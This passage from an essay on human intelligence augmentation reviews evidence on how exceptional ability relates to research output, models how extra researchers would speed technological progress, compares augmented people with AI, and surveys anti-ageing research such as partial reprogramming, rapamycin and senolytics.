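|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Under 2 per cent | 3.56 |
| Scientific or literary publication | Under 1 per cent | 4.55 to 4.97 |
| Patent | 1 per cent | 3.01 |
| Income in the top 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 2.31 |

These figures are odds ratios, but the company describes them as "times more likely", which overstates the differences. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 per cent of the bottom quarter earned doctorates, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47 per cent of the top quarter did, a little over twice the share. The differences are still large, though on a bell curve the two groups' average IQs would be only about 11 points apart.

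Lubinski and Benbow think earlier researchers believed in a threshold, beyond which more ability makes no difference, because their studies could not have detected a difference. To detect differences within the top 1 per cent, a study needs a test hard enough to separate people in that group, a large sample, outcomes that are rare even among gifted people, and enough years for careers to develop.

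The advantage could still come from good universities, which admit high scorers and then give them better teachers and contacts. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, tested part of this explanation on 1,586 people in the top 1 per cent by comparing those whose highest degree was at the same level. Among holders of bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, those with higher maths scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow add that similar results hold when researchers also account for the quality of the university. So elite education doesn't explain the whole pattern, though talented children may differ in other, unmeasured ways.

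The results are less dramatic at even higher levels of ability. Two groups of children, 320 from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University, had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. About three decades later, 44 per cent of the SMPY group had doctorates and 15 per cent had patents, compared with 37 and 9 per cent of the Duke group. These rates are very high, and Lubinski and Benbow report that such people accomplish more than typical members of the top 1 per cent.

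In the SMPY group, 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university, as did 4.3 per cent of the Duke group. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, put the figure at 4.1 per cent for two older SMPY groups, who were only in the top 1 per cent. People in the younger groups were a hundred times rarer but less than twice as likely to hold such a post. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the older groups had about ten more years to earn tenure. Tenure is also a poor measure of the best work, because someone who transforms a field and someone who does competent research can both have it.

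### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad provides a finer measure of ability. Teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems, for up to 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and compared their scores with their later careers.

Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a maths doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Someone who scored one standard deviation (11 points) above another participant would be expected to publish about a third more and receive about 60 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones.

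The gap was far wider for the best work. Among people with maths doctorates, Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as graduates of the ten top-ranked departments. That figure rests on only about nine winners, or 0.2 per cent of all the participants. It still suggests that ability matters more for exceptional discoveries than for routine papers.

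To check whether winning an Olympiad medal itself creates opportunities, Agarwal and Gaule compared people who narrowly won a medal with people who narrowly missed one. They found no sign that the medal improved later performance. But the scores reflect training as well as natural ability, and the authors take no position on which matters more.

Mathematics is also close to the best case for augmentation. Mathematicians need little besides time, colleagues and a library, and they don't have to wait for experiments or trials, so greater ability can lead fairly directly to results.

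### Opportunity, interests and drive

The Olympiad data also show that ability can go to waste. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Going by the gains per point above, this gap in output is about as large as the one associated with scoring 13 points lower, which is more than one SD. Agarwal and Gaule suggest several explanations, including worse universities and a greater need to earn money soon. They estimate that participants as a whole would have published about 10 per cent more if those from poorer countries had published as much as those from rich countries with the same scores.

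Background matters even more outside the group who have reached an international final. Agarwal and Gaule cite work by Bell and colleagues, who found that American children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. They also cite a Finnish study by Aghion and colleagues, in which scores on a visual and spatial test from the army's entrance exam had only a fairly weak correlation with becoming an inventor. This means that a high score is a poor guide to who will invent something. It doesn't rule out a strong effect at the top, because inventors are rare at every level of ability.

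The kind of ability matters too. SMPY researchers tested the spatial reasoning of 563 gifted teenagers, such as their ability to rotate shapes in the mind. By the age of 48, 160 of them had published research or obtained a patent. Those with patents had tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning, while those with scientific publications had tended to be strong in both and in mathematics. Selecting embryos on IQ alone would ignore these differences, and might produce fewer inventors than selecting for a better mix of abilities.

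Even the right mix of abilities isn't enough on its own. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) rejects the idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold, but it also finds that interests and preferences about how to live help explain which talented people choose scientific careers and stay in them. Studies of eminent scientists regularly mention an unusual capacity for hard work, which a higher IQ alone would not supply. Naturally gifted people may have more of this capacity, in which case their careers overstate what the same IQ would do for someone else. Comparing siblings could help separate these influences, as it does for polygenic scores, but neither SMPY nor the Olympiad study does this.

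### Nothing observed at 5 to 7 SDs

A score in the top 1 in 10,000 is about 3.7 SDs above the mean. If the 579 people in the SMPY and Duke groups followed the bell curve above that point, one or two of them would be above 5 SDs, and the chance that even one was above 6 SDs would be less than 1 in 100. The researchers could not have recognised such a person anyway, because some of these children were getting the top score on the exam before they were 13.

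The outcome measure also has a ceiling. SMPY's comparison counts people with at least one patent, so someone with one minor patent counts the same as someone with dozens of important ones. Once nearly everybody in a group has a patent, the measure has little room to rise, however able the next group is. The data therefore can't show whether the benefits of intelligence beyond 4 SDs grow faster, grow at the same rate or level off.

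In his *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen argues that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 adds much more to a person's expected benefit to the world than going from 100 to 130, though he marks the claim "citation needed". The Olympiad results offer some support, since a constant percentage gain per point means increasingly large absolute gains. But they cover one subject and a narrow group of people, and a trend that holds up to 4 SDs may not hold at 7.

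### Finite multiples and problems out of reach

People who extend the trend beyond the data rely on one of two models. In the finite-multiple model, a very able person produces as much as some finite number of ordinary researchers. If output doubled with each SD, someone at 7 SDs would produce as much as 32 researchers at 2 SDs, and if it tripled, as much as 243. These multiples are invented, but the answer clearly depends heavily on the growth rate. Under this model, augmentation would have the same effect as hiring more scientists, and a government could compare the costs of the two.

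The gradual rise in the SMPY and Olympiad data fits this model, with no level at which people suddenly begin to do a different kind of work. Groups also achieve things that none of their members could alone. A hospital, for example, can treat many more kinds of illness than any one doctor. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a preliminary survey by the research group AI Impacts, concludes that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. This shows that numbers help, but not that a large group can replace one much abler person.

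In the out-of-reach model, no number of ordinary researchers can solve certain problems. A discovery may require one person to hold many ideas in mind at once and see how they fit together. Ten people who each understand a tenth of the argument may never notice the connection. If a problem required ability 7 standard deviations above the mean, probably nobody now alive could solve it, even if everyone became a researcher.

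Benson-Tilsen chose his target with such problems in mind. He argues in the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that creating AGI safely probably requires solving philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the decades he thinks are available. He gives another reason in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Researchers can solve many problems by trial and error, but some problems allow only one or very few attempts. He thinks these depend especially on theory and foresight, so a large number of ordinary researchers would lose much of their usual advantage of being able to try more things.

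The best evidence for the out-of-reach model is indirect. People already differ in the most complicated idea they can follow, and a thousand people who can't follow a proof are unlikely to find it by working together. The fifty-fold difference in Fields Medals also supports the model. But that difference is finite, because mathematicians without Olympiad gold medals win Fields Medals too, so it could equally mean that the multiple is small for routine papers and large for major discoveries.

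History can't settle the matter either, because every problem that people have solved was within human reach. An unsolved problem may be beyond everyone now alive, or it may just need a better instrument or another thirty years of work. Ordinary researchers can also make a difficult problem easier by inventing notation, proving simpler results and writing software, so that a later researcher has less to hold in mind.

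Benson-Tilsen's deadline also makes the two models differ less in practice. If ordinary researchers would need 300 years to solve a problem and have only 30, the problem is effectively out of their reach, even if the finite-multiple model is correct. The models differ most when there is plenty of time, because the finite-multiple model then implies that ordinary researchers will eventually solve the problem and that augmentation only brings the solution sooner.

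The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, the favourite example in this debate, can illustrate either model. He did important work on quantum mechanics, game theory, nuclear weapons and the design of computers, a range that few teams could match. In 1930 he heard Kurt Gödel announce that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Within about two months von Neumann had worked out from this that such a system can't prove its own consistency, but Gödel had already found the same result. Von Neumann had also missed the original theorem, although he had been working on the foundations of mathematics. In this case his gift looks more like great speed than access to ideas that nobody else could have.

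His example proves little. People mention him because he succeeded, and they don't mention equally able people who had worse luck or other interests. His wealthy family paid for private tutors, and no reliable test places him at 5 standard deviations above the mean, let alone 7.

### The limits of one person

A commenter on the *Overview* thought that a single person at 7 SDs, counting traits such as sanity and drive as well as IQ, would probably be enough to put humanity on a path to success. The commenter expected someone above about 6.3 SDs to study and improve their own thinking, then use those improvements to improve it again. The main evidence was an impression of a few exceptional people, such as Albert Einstein, who the commenter guessed had reached general relativity about three times as fast as the rest of physics would have. The commenter admitted that this was very little to go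 on and knew of nobody who had improved their own thinking in this way.

Benson-Tilsen, more cautious, replied that one person can still attend to only one thing at a time, and has one pair of eyes and hands and a skull of fixed size. People can improve their own thinking, but it is hard to do and hard to pass on to others. He saw no reason for a sudden change near 6 SDs, but he thought the step from 5.5 to 7.5 SDs would be important because it would probably produce someone cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, who might be the first to have certain difficult thoughts.

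He also pointed out that a genius might not want to work on the problem that matters most, and that forcing them would be wrong. The studies suggest that very able people would often choose other work. Only 22 per cent of the Olympiad participants earned a doctorate in mathematics. In the groups that had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, 24 per cent of SMPY participants and 39 per cent of Duke participants had published a peer-reviewed article in any field. Others had argued cases before the US Supreme Court, produced music or played poker for a living.

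This is one reason Benson-Tilsen wants many such people, whom he compares to lottery tickets. He also thinks a large group of geniuses has power beyond that of its individual members, and gives the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as an example. A stronger method could produce more such people even if fewer people used it. By his calculation in the *FAQ*, if 10 per cent of people gained 0.5 SDs, there would be about 1.6 times as many people with an IQ of at least 160. If only 1 per cent gained 3 SDs, there would be about 50 times as many. If augmented people published at the same rates as the SMPY and Duke groups, between 240 and 390 of every 1,000 would ever publish research, and fewer still would choose to work on ageing, energy or spaceflight.

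## From more able researchers to faster progress

Someone who does the work of 100 researchers is still only one of millions of people doing research, and progress seems to get harder the further it goes. Economists describe both effects with an equation called the idea production function. In the form that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, it is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

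- A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.
- S is research effort, counted in effective researchers, so a person who does the work of 100 counts as 100.
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If it is below 1, growth rises by less, because people duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
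- β (beta) describes how much harder progress gets as technology advances. If β is 0, it gets no harder. The higher β is, the more effort each further 1 per cent takes.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by S, so it falls as technology advances whenever β is above 0.

### How fast research productivity has fallen

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found research productivity falling in almost every area it examined. In computing, doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 per cent a year, according to a summary of the results in *Below the Surface* (2026). Bloom's team calculated that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

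These figures can be used to estimate β, which, if λ is 1, equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. US technology, measured by TFP, has grown by about 1.65 per cent a year, which puts β at about 3.1. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, got 2.5 and 2.6 when they measured research effort in two other ways. The table uses the first of these alternatives, and its last column shows how much a permanent doubling of research effort would eventually raise the level of technology, calculated from β.

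| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | Eventual gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 32% |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | About 32-fold |
| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 54% |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 | 11% to 20% |

Fields differ greatly. Chip research had become much less productive, but chips were improving so fast that doubling research effort would still have been worth about ten years of progress. In cotton, research productivity either fell or rose, depending on which research Bloom's team counted. In the drug industry, research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed very little trend. Productivity there had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but it had partly recovered by 2014, when it was down by a factor of 5.

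### Disputes over the measurement

In the main published criticism, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show that the chip result depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, but rose more than 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom's team used percentages for chips but counted extra years of life for medicine. They concede that they chose their definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

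This dispute matters less for augmentation than it first appears, because raising technology by 25 per cent takes the same effort whether one calls the result a single idea or a thousand. Guzey and colleagues raise a more serious objection to TFP itself, which they call a terrible measure of innovation. If technology had grown twice as fast as TFP indicates, β would be about 1.5, and doubling research effort would eventually raise technology by 56 per cent instead of 25.

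Measuring research effort is just as hard. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report that often no available measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This makes 3.1 a rough figure, though it is hardly evidence that research is useless. They also cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that new researchers may be less productive than the average. Bloom's team crudely corrected for falling talent among graduates, which reduced the yearly decline from about 5 per cent to 4.1. If a shortage of talent causes part of the decline, raising talent would help more than the headline figures suggest.

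Other critics accept that progress per researcher has fallen but dispute the reason. The essay *Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas* warns against blaming the nature of ideas before ruling out other causes. *Below the Surface* suggests two: funders tend to reject unusual proposals, and research teams keep growing, although small teams produce more of the work that overturns existing ideas. Bloom's team mention that in medicine, more and more companies may be repeating one another's failed research. Augmented people working in the same institutions would face the same obstacles. Funding reform could start now, and it might also be cheaper than raising a generation of enhanced people.

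*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five ways to measure research productivity and notes that they don't move together. A more optimistic reply, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find, but points out that people also get better at finding them and that growth has sped up over the long run. The equation is consistent with this, because research effort also grew over that period. So falling research productivity is no reason to expect progress to stop.

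### A group of 100,000

Estimating how much augmented researchers would add requires a count of today's researchers, and 10 million is a reasonable round number. *How many people in the world do research and development?* cites a UNESCO count of 7.8 million in 2013 and calls it an undercount; the 10 million also allows for growth since then. The UNESCO figure is in full-time equivalents, which Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025) explains as hours spent on research divided by normal working hours, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one.

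Adding 100,000 augmented researchers, each as productive as 100 ordinary ones, would be equivalent to adding 10 million ordinary researchers and would double the world's research effort. The figure of 100 is an assumption, chosen between the 32 and 243 that came from output doubling or tripling with each SD. If augmented people were as likely to publish as the most gifted groups in the ability studies, it would take roughly 260,000 to 420,000 of them to supply 100,000 who ever published.

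With λ at 1, doubling the world's research effort for good would at first double technology's growth rate, to about 3.3 per cent a year. But as people used up the easier discoveries sooner, the next ones would be harder, and growth would sink back towards its old rate. It would get there once A^β was double what it would otherwise have been. Technology (A) would then be only about 25 per cent better than without the extra research, since 2^(1/3.1) is about 1.25. After 20 years, the gain would be about 17 per cent.

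A gain of 25 per cent is about 13 years' worth of growth at the past rate. The match with the 13-year doubling time is no coincidence. If research effort doubles every 13 years anyway, the augmented group gives the world today the effort it would otherwise have had 13 years later. The same reasoning works for other sizes of group:

| Augmented researchers | Total research effort | Technology after 20 years | Technology eventually | Eventual head start |
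|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 2 years |
| 100,000 | 2 times | 1.17 times | 1.25 times | 13 years |
| 1 million | 11 times | 1.9 times | 2.2 times | 45 years |
| 10 million | 101 times | 3.8 times | 4.4 times | 87 years |

The table shows technology relative to a world without the group. Beyond 100,000, each tenfold increase in the group's size adds about the same number of years, so there is no size at which progress suddenly speeds up.

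A lower λ would not change the eventual gain, because we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data. If λ were 0.5, β would be about 1.55 and the eventual gain would still be 25 per cent, but it would arrive more slowly, reaching only about 10 per cent after 20 years. This slower path is quite plausible, since Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to added research effort. Diminishing returns might affect augmented researchers less than a larger workforce, because one person who does the work of 100 doesn't duplicate her own experiments or wait for colleagues to reply.

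### Growth in the group's numbers

The table assumes that the augmented group grows in step with the rest of research. If the group stayed at 100,000 while ordinary research effort doubled every 13 years, its share of the total would fall from a half to a third after 13 years and a fifth after 26, and the head start it provides would shrink towards zero.

Technology can keep growing at a faster rate only if research effort does too. In the long run, the growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of S. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) treats this relationship as the core of what he calls semi-endogenous growth theory. Doubling the long-run growth rate would require research effort to double every six and a half years instead of every 13. Starting from the doubled total, this would require about 41 million augmented researchers after 50 years, or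 one for every 200 people now alive. That could be possible if a safe method becomes cheap, but it can't go on indefinitely, because the world would run out of people to train. After that, sustaining the faster growth would require each generation to be more able than the last.

Without augmentation, research may not keep growing at its past rate. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* attributes much of US growth over the past half-century to rising education, better use of talent and a growing share of people in research. None of these can rise for ever, so growth could slow markedly, and the first effect of augmentation might be to prevent that slowdown. The paper also discusses "finding new Einsteins", talented people whom the world has so far overlooked, which would increase research effort without any advance in biology.

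If ordinary research effort stopped growing, augmentation would look much better. With λ at 1, the equation implies that moving between two levels of technology takes a fixed number of researcher-years. A goal that 10 million researchers would reach in 50 years needs 500 million researcher-years. Adding the 100,000 augmented researchers would cut the wait to 25 years, and adding a million would cut it to about four and a half. Waiting time is a fairer test of the replacement claim than the 25 per cent figure, because people who want a cure care about when it arrives, not about the general level of technology.

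The group could also concentrate on one problem. In a field with 100,000 ordinary researchers, 100,000 augmented colleagues would multiply the research effort by 101. A goal 50 years away would take six months, which is absurd for anything that involves growing cells or building machines. With λ at 0.5, the same group would take five years. Because the result depends so heavily on λ, it helps to look at what researchers spend their time waiting for.

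### When only exceptional minds will do

This section has so far treated ability and numbers as interchangeable. But if some problems are too hard for ordinary researchers, S for those problems should count only the people who can contribute. Suppose 100 people can now do useful work on a problem. Adding 100,000 more of similar ability would multiply the effort by about 1,000. If nobody alive can contribute, S is zero without augmentation. One such problem could block a goal that depends on solving it, though people might find another way to reach the goal.

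The best case that ability matters this much in biology is in Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, new kinds of microscope and genome sequencing. He thinks "a lot more talented, creative researchers" could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company, and wants to show what AI could do, but this claim is about talent, so it applies to augmented people too.

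One of his reasons is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that scientists tend to make them later than they could have. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes in general. He also points out that many successful projects began with little money.

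The evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. A scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money and better students, which helps with the next. The CRISPR example is also picked with hindsight, since thousands of other curiosities in bacteria have led nowhere. And because unaugmented people found CRISPR, it is better evidence that more able researchers would have a large but finite advantage in speed than that they would solve problems wholly out of reach for everyone else.

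### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008) offers a different explanation for falling research productivity, one that gives augmentation a more specific role. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, he argues that because people are born knowing nothing, each generation has more to learn as knowledge accumulates before it can add anything. Would-be inventors can study for longer or master a narrower field, but both reduce what one person can achieve. They then need teams to cover the range of knowledge that one person used to master.

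Jones tested this on a large dataset on inventors. According to the abstract that Klein (2009) quotes in *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge*, age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all increased over time. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more accumulated knowledge, but age at first invention varied surprisingly little between fields. Inventors in fields with more knowledge seem to specialise more instead of studying for longer. *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026) recounts separate work by Jones on Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, which found that the average age at a great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

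Faster learners could ease this burden by starting research earlier. Someone who trains for 12 years from the age of 18 and retires at 65 has 35 years for research. Learning twice as fast would give her 41, a gain of only 17 per cent. Mastering more fields is probably worth more. Someone who has mastered four fields can notice connections between six pairs of fields without help, compared with one pair for someone who has mastered two. Such people could also work in smaller teams, which might restore some of the originality that large teams seem to lose.

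This is a good argument for augmentation, but scientists learn some things by handling equipment and watching experiments fail, and augmentation may not speed this up much. Augmented people would also add to the knowledge their successors had to master. Search tools and software can spare ordinary researchers some of the learning, which would reduce the extra benefit of augmentation.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

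Amodei argues that people should think about intelligence as economists think about labour. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from another genius, just as an air force without planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five factors that can limit even a very intelligent mind.

Cells and animals take time to grow, and hardware takes time to build. Experiments also often depend on the results of earlier ones, so a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

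A lack of data limits progress in some fields. Particle physicists, for example, already have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A cleverer physicist would mainly help by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Intrinsic complexity can limit prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, making measurements a thousand times more precise extends a forecast by only about ten days.

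Laws, clinical trials, habits and governments slow progress, sometimes for good reasons. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of useful technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back.

*Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Only the last of these is absolute. Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get round the others over time, for instance by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells. He also thinks many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect could get through trials much faster.

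Dario Amodei estimates overall that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He doubts that 100 years could fit into one, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* questioned how anyone could be confident that a much smarter mind would find no way around these delays. Nobody can be confident of that, but this doesn't show that a way exists.

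Even tenfold compression would be hard for augmented people to achieve. If research effort would otherwise have stayed flat, ten times the effort would fit 50 years of progress into five. But if effort would have doubled every 13 years, those 50 years would include much more work, and doing it in five would take about 50 times today's effort. If each augmented researcher did the work of 100 ordinary ones, that would require nearly 5 million augmented researchers, assuming that λ is 1 and that biology behaves like the whole economy.

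### Thinking time and waiting time

These limits also affect the comparison with AI. Suppose ordinary researchers would take 100 years to reach some goal, partly thinking and partly waiting for experiments, construction and approvals. Suppose also that augmented people do the thinking ten times as fast and AI a thousand times as fast (both multiples are invented), but that neither can shorten the waiting.

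| Thinking | Waiting | Time with augmented people | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 years | 10 years | 19 years | 10 years |
| 50 years | 50 years | 55 years | 50 years |
| 10 years | 90 years | 91 years | 90 years |

AI has a hundredfold advantage over augmented people in thinking in every row, but its lead falls from nine years to one as the share of waiting rises. The time augmented people save also falls, from 81 years to nine, so they come closest to matching AI on goals where neither saves much time. They save the most time on goals that consist mainly of thinking, but AI finishes those in about half the time they take.

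The comparison changes if greater intelligence also reduces the waiting. A better theory may rule out nine experiments in advance, and a better instrument may produce in a day a result that used to take a year. If AI were much better at this than augmented people, its lead would grow again, even on goals that depend on experiments. Amodei's tenfold limit for biology implies that unavoidable waiting takes up about a tenth of the time, as in the table's first row. If it takes up half, neither augmented people nor AI could more than double the speed.

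Part of the waiting is due to institutions rather than nature, and ordinary people can shorten that part too. Regulators approved mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, far faster than usual, and Amodei thinks they could arguably have done it in two. That would have required different rules and more tolerance for risk, but not more intelligent people.

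## Curing ageing without general AI

Research on ageing requires unusually long waits, because the surest way to learn whether a treatment lengthens life is to give it to people and see when they die. Cleverer researchers could shorten some parts of this work much more than others. How much that would help depends on what a cure has to achieve.

### Death rates that double every eight years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's risk of dying rises by about the same percentage with each year of age. The risk doubles roughly every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. As a formula, Gompertz's law is:

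death rate at age t = α × e^(βt)

Here α sets the level of risk and β sets how fast it rises with age. For US men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives a β of 0.085, so the risk rises by almost 9 per cent with each year of age and doubles every 8.2 years. The rise seems to slow after 80, though errors in the data on very old people may exaggerate the slowdown.

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the number of every 100,000 Americans who would survive to each age at 2024 death rates. The table converts these counts into yearly death rates. Its last column shows how many more years people would live on average if their death rate stayed constant, which is 1 divided by the rate.

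| Age | Share who die each year | Average years left now | Average years left if the rate stopped rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | 0.083% | 60 | 1,200 |
| 40–45 | 0.24% | 41 | 410 |
| 60–65 | 1.0% | 24 | 97 |
| 80–85 | 6.0% | 9 | 17 |

A treatment that stopped 60-year-olds from ageing biologically would give them another 97 years on average. One that permanently returned everybody to the death rate of a 20-year-old would give them about 1,200. They would still die of accidents, violence, suicide and infections, half of them within about 840 years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets an average of about 1,400 years because he starts from a slightly lower death rate for healthy young adults.

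Curing diseases one at a time would fall far short of curing ageing. Around 2000, an American had a 31 per cent chance of dying of heart disease, yet eliminating it would have added only about four years to life expectancy, according to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*. Keyfitz (1977) explains that the gain depends on how long the people saved would live before dying of something else. Most victims of heart disease are old, and their risk of dying from other causes is rising too. In the 2020 data that *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* examines, death rates from heart disease and cancer both rose by about 10 per cent with each year of age.

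Even large cuts in death rates add surprisingly little to lifespan if ageing continues at the same pace. Halving the death rate at every age delays each level of risk by eight years, so it adds about eight years of life. Cutting every death rate by 99 per cent would add only about 53 years. To add centuries, doctors would have to flatten the rise in death rates with age or keep lowering the rates.

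The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey argues in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that modest early success against ageing could lead to very long lives if treatments kept improving, because the first treatments only have to keep patients alive until better ones arrive. If medicine reduced the death rate at each age by about 10 per cent a year, a person's risk of dying would stay level as they grew older. In rich countries, death rates in old age have fallen by roughly 1 or 2 per cent a year.

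Recent trends do not suggest that escape velocity is near. US life expectancy rose by 0.6 years in 2024, but Arias and colleagues attribute 45 per cent of the improvement to fewer accidental deaths and 11 per cent to fewer deaths from COVID. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* reports that progress has slowed in Western Europe, but also notes that many people in the 1960s thought it was over, just before large advances against heart disease. No natural law requires death rates to climb with age as ours do. *Hacking Aging* points out that they can stay level for long periods or even fall.

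### Resetting old cells

Partial reprogramming is the most ambitious treatment now in human trials. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to return adult cells to an embryo-like state. Partial reprogramming stops much earlier, so an old cell regains some youthful features but remains the same type of cell. Life Biosciences, a Boston company, uses three of the four genes. It leaves out c-MYC because it is strongly associated with cancer, according to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*.

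The trial grew out of a 2020 experiment in which David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators switched on the three genes in mice with damaged optic nerves. The nerve cells regenerated, and old mice and mice with glaucoma regained lost vision, according to *World-first* (Ledford, 2026). In June 2026 the company announced that it had treated its first patient. A single injection into the eye delivers the genes inside a virus. The genes work only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can stop the process.

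Life Biosciences (2026) published its first human results on 8 October. After 56 days, none of three patients with glaucoma had had a serious side effect, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two of the patients improved on a standard vision test, detecting light less than half as bright as before at 28 per cent or more of the points tested.

These results are encouraging but very weak evidence. The trial has no comparison group, and glaucoma patients' vision scores can vary between visits or improve with practice. Even if the treatment caused serious side effects in half of all patients, there would be a one in eight chance of seeing none in three patients. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, also describes the improvements in vision as early signs.

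A treatment that improves the optic nerve would not necessarily lengthen life. The best-known lifespan result comes from very old mice, in which researchers at Rejuvenate Bio activated the same three genes throughout the body. The treatment roughly doubled the time the mice had left, from about 9 weeks to 18, which lengthened their lives overall by about 7 per cent. Life Biosciences' chief scientist told Ledford that the company is not currently attempting whole-body rejuvenation. Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity medicine company, said that reprogramming has great promise but also a high potential for "catastrophic side effects". An expert in cancer cell biology who co-wrote *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* doubts that anyone could strike the right balance across all the cells of an adult.

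### Drugs, senescent cells and new organs

Drugs are much easier to give. According to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, research on them began in earnest after scientists nearly doubled a worm's lifespan by silencing one gene. The gains in mice are smaller. The most dependable drug is rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune systems of transplant patients. In 2009 a US testing programme reported that starting rapamycin late in life extended the lifespan of male mice by 9 per cent and of females by 14 per cent. Later experiments with higher doses extended median lifespan by about a quarter.

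If rapamycin lengthened human lives by a quarter, people would gain about 20 years, but nobody knows whether its effect in mice carries over to humans. One reason for doubt is that laboratory mice die mainly of cancer, which rapamycin slows. In one trial, healthy adults who took low weekly doses for 48 weeks did not lose a significant amount of abdominal fat, the trial's main outcome. In 2019, a related drug failed to prevent respiratory illness in older people. The planners of a six-year, 3,000-person trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, spent years looking for the money.

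Senescent cells are another target. They have stopped working properly but do not die, and they release signals that inflame the tissue around them. In 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic engineered mice so that a drug would kill many of these cells, and the median lifespan rose by about a quarter. Patients do not carry the engineered gene, so doctors need drugs that recognise senescent cells without it. Unity Biotechnology injected one into arthritic knees, but in 2020 the company reported that the drug relieved pain no better than a placebo. In a later trial, researchers gave two other drugs to older women and found no clear difference in the trial's main measure of bone loss. Some senescent cells also help wounds heal, so killing all of them could do harm.

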